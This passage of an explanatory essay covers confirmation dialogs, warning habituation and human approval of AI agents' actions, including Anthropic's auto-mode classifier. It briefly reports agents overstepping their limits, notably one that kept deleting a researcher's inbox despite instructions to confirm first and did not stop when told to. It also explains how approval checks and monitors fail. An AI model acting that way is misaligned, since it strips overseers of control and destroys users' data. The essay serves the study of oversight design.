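A confirmation dialog is meant to catch a slip just before it takes effect. Suppose someone wants to delete the file "Customers 2015" but clicks "Customers 2025". The dialog reads "Delete Customers 2025?", and the person sees the wrong year and cancels. A dialog rarely stops a mistaken plan, because someone who wrongly believes nobody needs the 2025 list will see the name they expect and confirm the deletion.

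Confirmation dialogs fail to stop even slips once people stop reading them. Someone who deletes 1,000 files a year and picks the wrong one five times should click OK 995 times, and soon learns to do it without looking. According to Salon (2000), the interface designer Jef Raskin argued that people click OK by habit even when the warning is about erasing a whole disk. His son Aza makes the same case in A List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. Closing a window and clicking "Okay" become a single gesture, and the person realises the error a split second after losing the work. A louder warning only makes people want to get rid of it faster. Aza would replace the question with undo, as Gmail does when it deletes a message at once and shows an undo link. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, wants to remove all confirmation dialogs, and says he has never seen anyone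 read one, realise the mistake and click No.

Some actions, however, have no undo. One reader of Aza Raskin's article had just deleted a phone contact by scrolling one option too far. The phone offered neither a warning nor an undo, and the reader would have welcomed a warning. A designer's column, *"Are You Sure?" vs. Undo*, also favors undo but acknowledges that it is hard to build for databases and online services. Dix and colleagues worried that undo makes people reckless. They wanted programs to follow a principle of "confirmation before commitment", which means asking before any step the user cannot undo.

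The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Aza Raskin's examples are unsaved documents, emails moved to the trash and calendar events, and a program can keep a copy of each. The argument for undo also assumes that people notice mistakes quickly. One defender wrote in the comments that people almost always realise within a second or two that they have destroyed their work. That is plausible for someone at a screen, but the company took ten days to learn of its agent's wrong merge. For an agent, undo can replace asking first only if it stays available that long.

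### How quickly people stop reading

Brain scans show people getting used to warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes, and showed them each warning four times a day. Attention fell within each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week.

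Looking at 260 images a day in a scanner is not a normal situation, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones. Each weekday, 102 students chose, installed and ranked three apps from an online store. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on the rule.

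At first the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance refused 76%. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings per weekday, so even a few prompts a day can wear people down. Boredom may not fully explain the drop, though. Nothing bad had happened to anyone who ignored a warning, so some students may have concluded that the risk was small.

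Designers have also tried to stop people from confirming by habit. In the game Guild Wars, players who want to delete a character must type its name. Aza Raskin objects that people then concentrate on the typing rather than on whether they want to delete anything. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, offer some evidence in favor of requiring more than a click. They showed people the same dialog repeatedly, then changed part of its text. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. With two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text, repetition made no difference.

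Noticing a changed word is easier than reconsidering a decision, so the experiment doesn't fully answer Aza Raskin's objection. If the player types the name they have in mind, the program can catch a wrong click by itself, because that name won't match the one they clicked. Copying the name from the dialog does little to confirm the player's choice, since the names will match even after a wrong click.

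### Warnings that people heed

The best evidence that warnings can work comes from browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined how users responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The users had agreed to share this data. The table shows the share of warnings that users ignored and continued to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
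| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify a secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two warnings are almost always right, and most people who saw them turned back. The third is often a false alarm, because many website owners set up their security certificates incorrectly. Chrome users clicked through the most common version of this warning 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a rarer version about expired certificates. They also clicked through the common one faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of fatigue and advise designers to limit how many warnings people see.

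Extra clicks did little to stop people from dismissing browser warnings. Chrome's warning about harmful software took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet more people continued past the warning in Chrome. Wording and layout seem to matter more. When Google later redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

Part of the gap between the two browsers on insecure connections comes from how often they showed the warning. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back at one site's warning and visited another site nine times would have ignored 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

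### When a person approves an agent's call

Approval prompts for agents resemble the worst of these warnings because they are frequent and most concern harmless actions. They are also harder to answer than an ordinary dialog, because the person didn't choose the action. Someone who clicks "Delete" can compare the name in the dialog with what they meant to delete, but someone approving an agent's action first has to work out what it would do and then whether the task needs it.

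Approval prompts often don't help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. Some ask only "Allow this action?". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what would happen to their files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on what the script contains. The reports show the difficulties these reviewers faced, but because they cover only failures, they can't show how often review succeeds.

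Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Yet an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without a close look more often than those who did not. Knowing the risks evidently doesn't prevent careless approval, though the heaviest users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

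*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust. It also points out that a refusal can be ambiguous. A person who refuses a command may object only to that command or to its whole purpose. If the agent assumes they object only to the command, it will look for another way to get the same result. A prompt could let the person specify which they mean.

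The program that runs the tools also has to enforce the pause. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

### What Anthropic measured and changed

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and terminal command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that they approved 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

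If only 3% of requests are objectionable, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice the bad requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, in each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

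Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to allow each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

The testers were working in a test environment and might well have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. But the decline over a session fits earlier research on warnings, and realistic conditions seem very unlikely to close such a large gap.

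Anthropic made the classifier available in March 2026, under the name "auto mode", and began making it the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. It works like this:

1. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. The user can review the edits later through version control.
2. The classifier examines most other actions. It gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision.
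3. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to asking a person about each action.

In an earlier evaluation on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledges that the system is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

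### When the agent answers the question

An agent can also encounter confirmation prompts itself. Some tools require the caller to fill in a "confirm" field, and an agent that operates a computer by clicking will run into dialogs meant for people.

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared group of computers, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the deletion tool had required the caller to type the job's name, the agent would have supplied the name it had just chosen. That confirmation would only have repeated the agent's guess, whereas a person who types a name from memory provides a separate record of what they meant.

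A confirmation of this kind can still catch an occasional slip. If a tool asks for both a customer's number and surname, and the agent copies one digit wrong, the two probably won't match. But the check has to provide new information to catch a mistaken plan. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent had guessed that its command would affect only the test environment. Railway's API could have responded to the first request by describing the volume, including that it held a live database and that its backups would be deleted too, and required a second request to proceed. That might have made the agent stop, and it would have given a classifier or a person a much better chance of catching the mistake.

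Anthropic has added a similar check. The classifier now receives a list of changed files before a command runs that could discard a developer's unsaved work in Git. Anthropic doesn't report how many errors this prevents.

### What 1,904 approval points show

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often an agent would have to stop if a program asked for approval based on their reversibility classes. In recordings of agents working on simulated tasks, they marked each call where their system would have asked. The recordings included 1,209 ordinary runs, in which nobody was attacking the agent, and these runs contained 8,761 calls.

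The system would have prompted the user 1,904 times, which is about 1.6 times per run, or before 22% of calls. Waghmare and Sufi compared this with a much simpler rule that requires approval for anything that isn't a read, which would have produced 1,895 prompts. Their five classes and hundreds of labels would have added only nine prompts overall, and the number of prompts was the same under both approaches in 1,196 of the 1,209 runs. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had succeeded would have finished without a prompt.

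These figures measure the burden on the user but not the harm prevented, because nobody saw a prompt. The replay can't show whether a person would have approved, how long they would have taken, or what the agent would have done after a refusal. It still counts the later calls, even though a refusal might have changed all of them.

The more detailed rule did better on recordings in which someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. In 29 of these, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action. The detailed rule would have triggered a prompt before all 29 actions, and the simple rule before 18. All 11 extra prompts depend on treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak out. A prompt only helps if the person refuses the action, and if people caught dangerous actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would have stopped about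 four of the 29.

### Asking only when nothing can reverse the action

If people can read only a few prompts carefully, the program should save prompts for irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy for each class of action. An agent may take harmless actions freely, and restorable ones if it reports them afterwards. It should ask before taking actions that someone can compensate for, or stay within a pre-approved budget. It should ask each time about actions that are hard to recover from, and never take irreversible ones on its own authority.

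If an agent asked for confirmation only before using the irreversible tools in the registry, it could skip the prompt for just 57 of the 172 tools in the last three classes. This is because sending content to outsiders counts as irreversible and is a large part of what agents are for.

Saving a copy before each change makes the change reversible, so it should remove some prompts. In the replay, it removed only one of the 1,904. The recorded tasks contained very few changes to private files, so it would probably remove many more for an agent that mostly edits code or documents.

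A wrong label also does more harm under a policy like this. The agent may destroy something without asking if the label is too mild, while a label that is too severe leads to a pointless question and makes the user a little more likely to click through the next one. When Waghmare and Sufi replaced their own registry with the hints that tool developers supply, the decision about whether to ask changed for 61 of 481 tools. Using the hints, the agent would have skipped the question for 20 tools that needed it according to the registry, and asked it for 41 that did not.

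The registry may be no more reliable, because its review moved nearly every restorable tool into a more severe class. If the reviewer was right, almost every action that changes data would need a prompt, and the policy would again be close to the simple rule. The dispute over labels therefore also affects how many prompts people will have to read.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone. "Delete 12 files (recoverable until 1 October)" and "Delete 12 files (permanent)" call for different amounts of care, and a person who mostly sees the first kind might still pay attention to the second. The two should also look different, because people who have learned to dismiss a routine notification tend to dismiss a rare warning that resembles it.

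### Approving a plan or a rule

Agents can also ask less often by asking about more at once. Some present a plan and, once the user approves it, carry out the steps without further prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users could hardly reject that many plans without reading them, though they probably rejected many of them because they preferred another approach, not because they had spotted a danger.

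Reviewing a plan also gives a person the best chance of catching a mistake in the agent's reasoning. Suppose the company's agent had written, "I will merge any two entries with the same surname and address." An office manager reading that may immediately think of families. If asked to approve 40 separate merges by customer number, the same manager would have had to find the problem in the data. A vaguer plan, such as "merge 40 duplicates", would have hidden it.

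Rules set in advance have been less successful. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some approved every action individually, and some had a model review them. Others first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

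The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who wrote rules blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people who reviewed every action. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. They may have felt that an action was safer because their own rule had flagged it, but the experiment wasn't designed to explain the difference in blocking rates.

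The people who saw all 18 prompts did much better than Anthropic's testers, which is encouraging. But the tasks were very different, and Yan's participants had only a short series of prompts to read, about everyday matters such as purchases and messages.

For the customer list, the company could have the manager approve the merging rule first and then the emails, because sending them is the only step that can't be reversed. The program should limit the agent to the 40 pairs in the approved plan and ask again if the agent tries to add another. A manager who got a separate prompt for each of the 40 emails could easily stop reading them. A single page would work better, showing each recipient's address, the name in the greeting and the two original entries side by side, with pairs that have different first names or birth dates at the top. The father's name would then appear near the top, next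 to his daughter's address.
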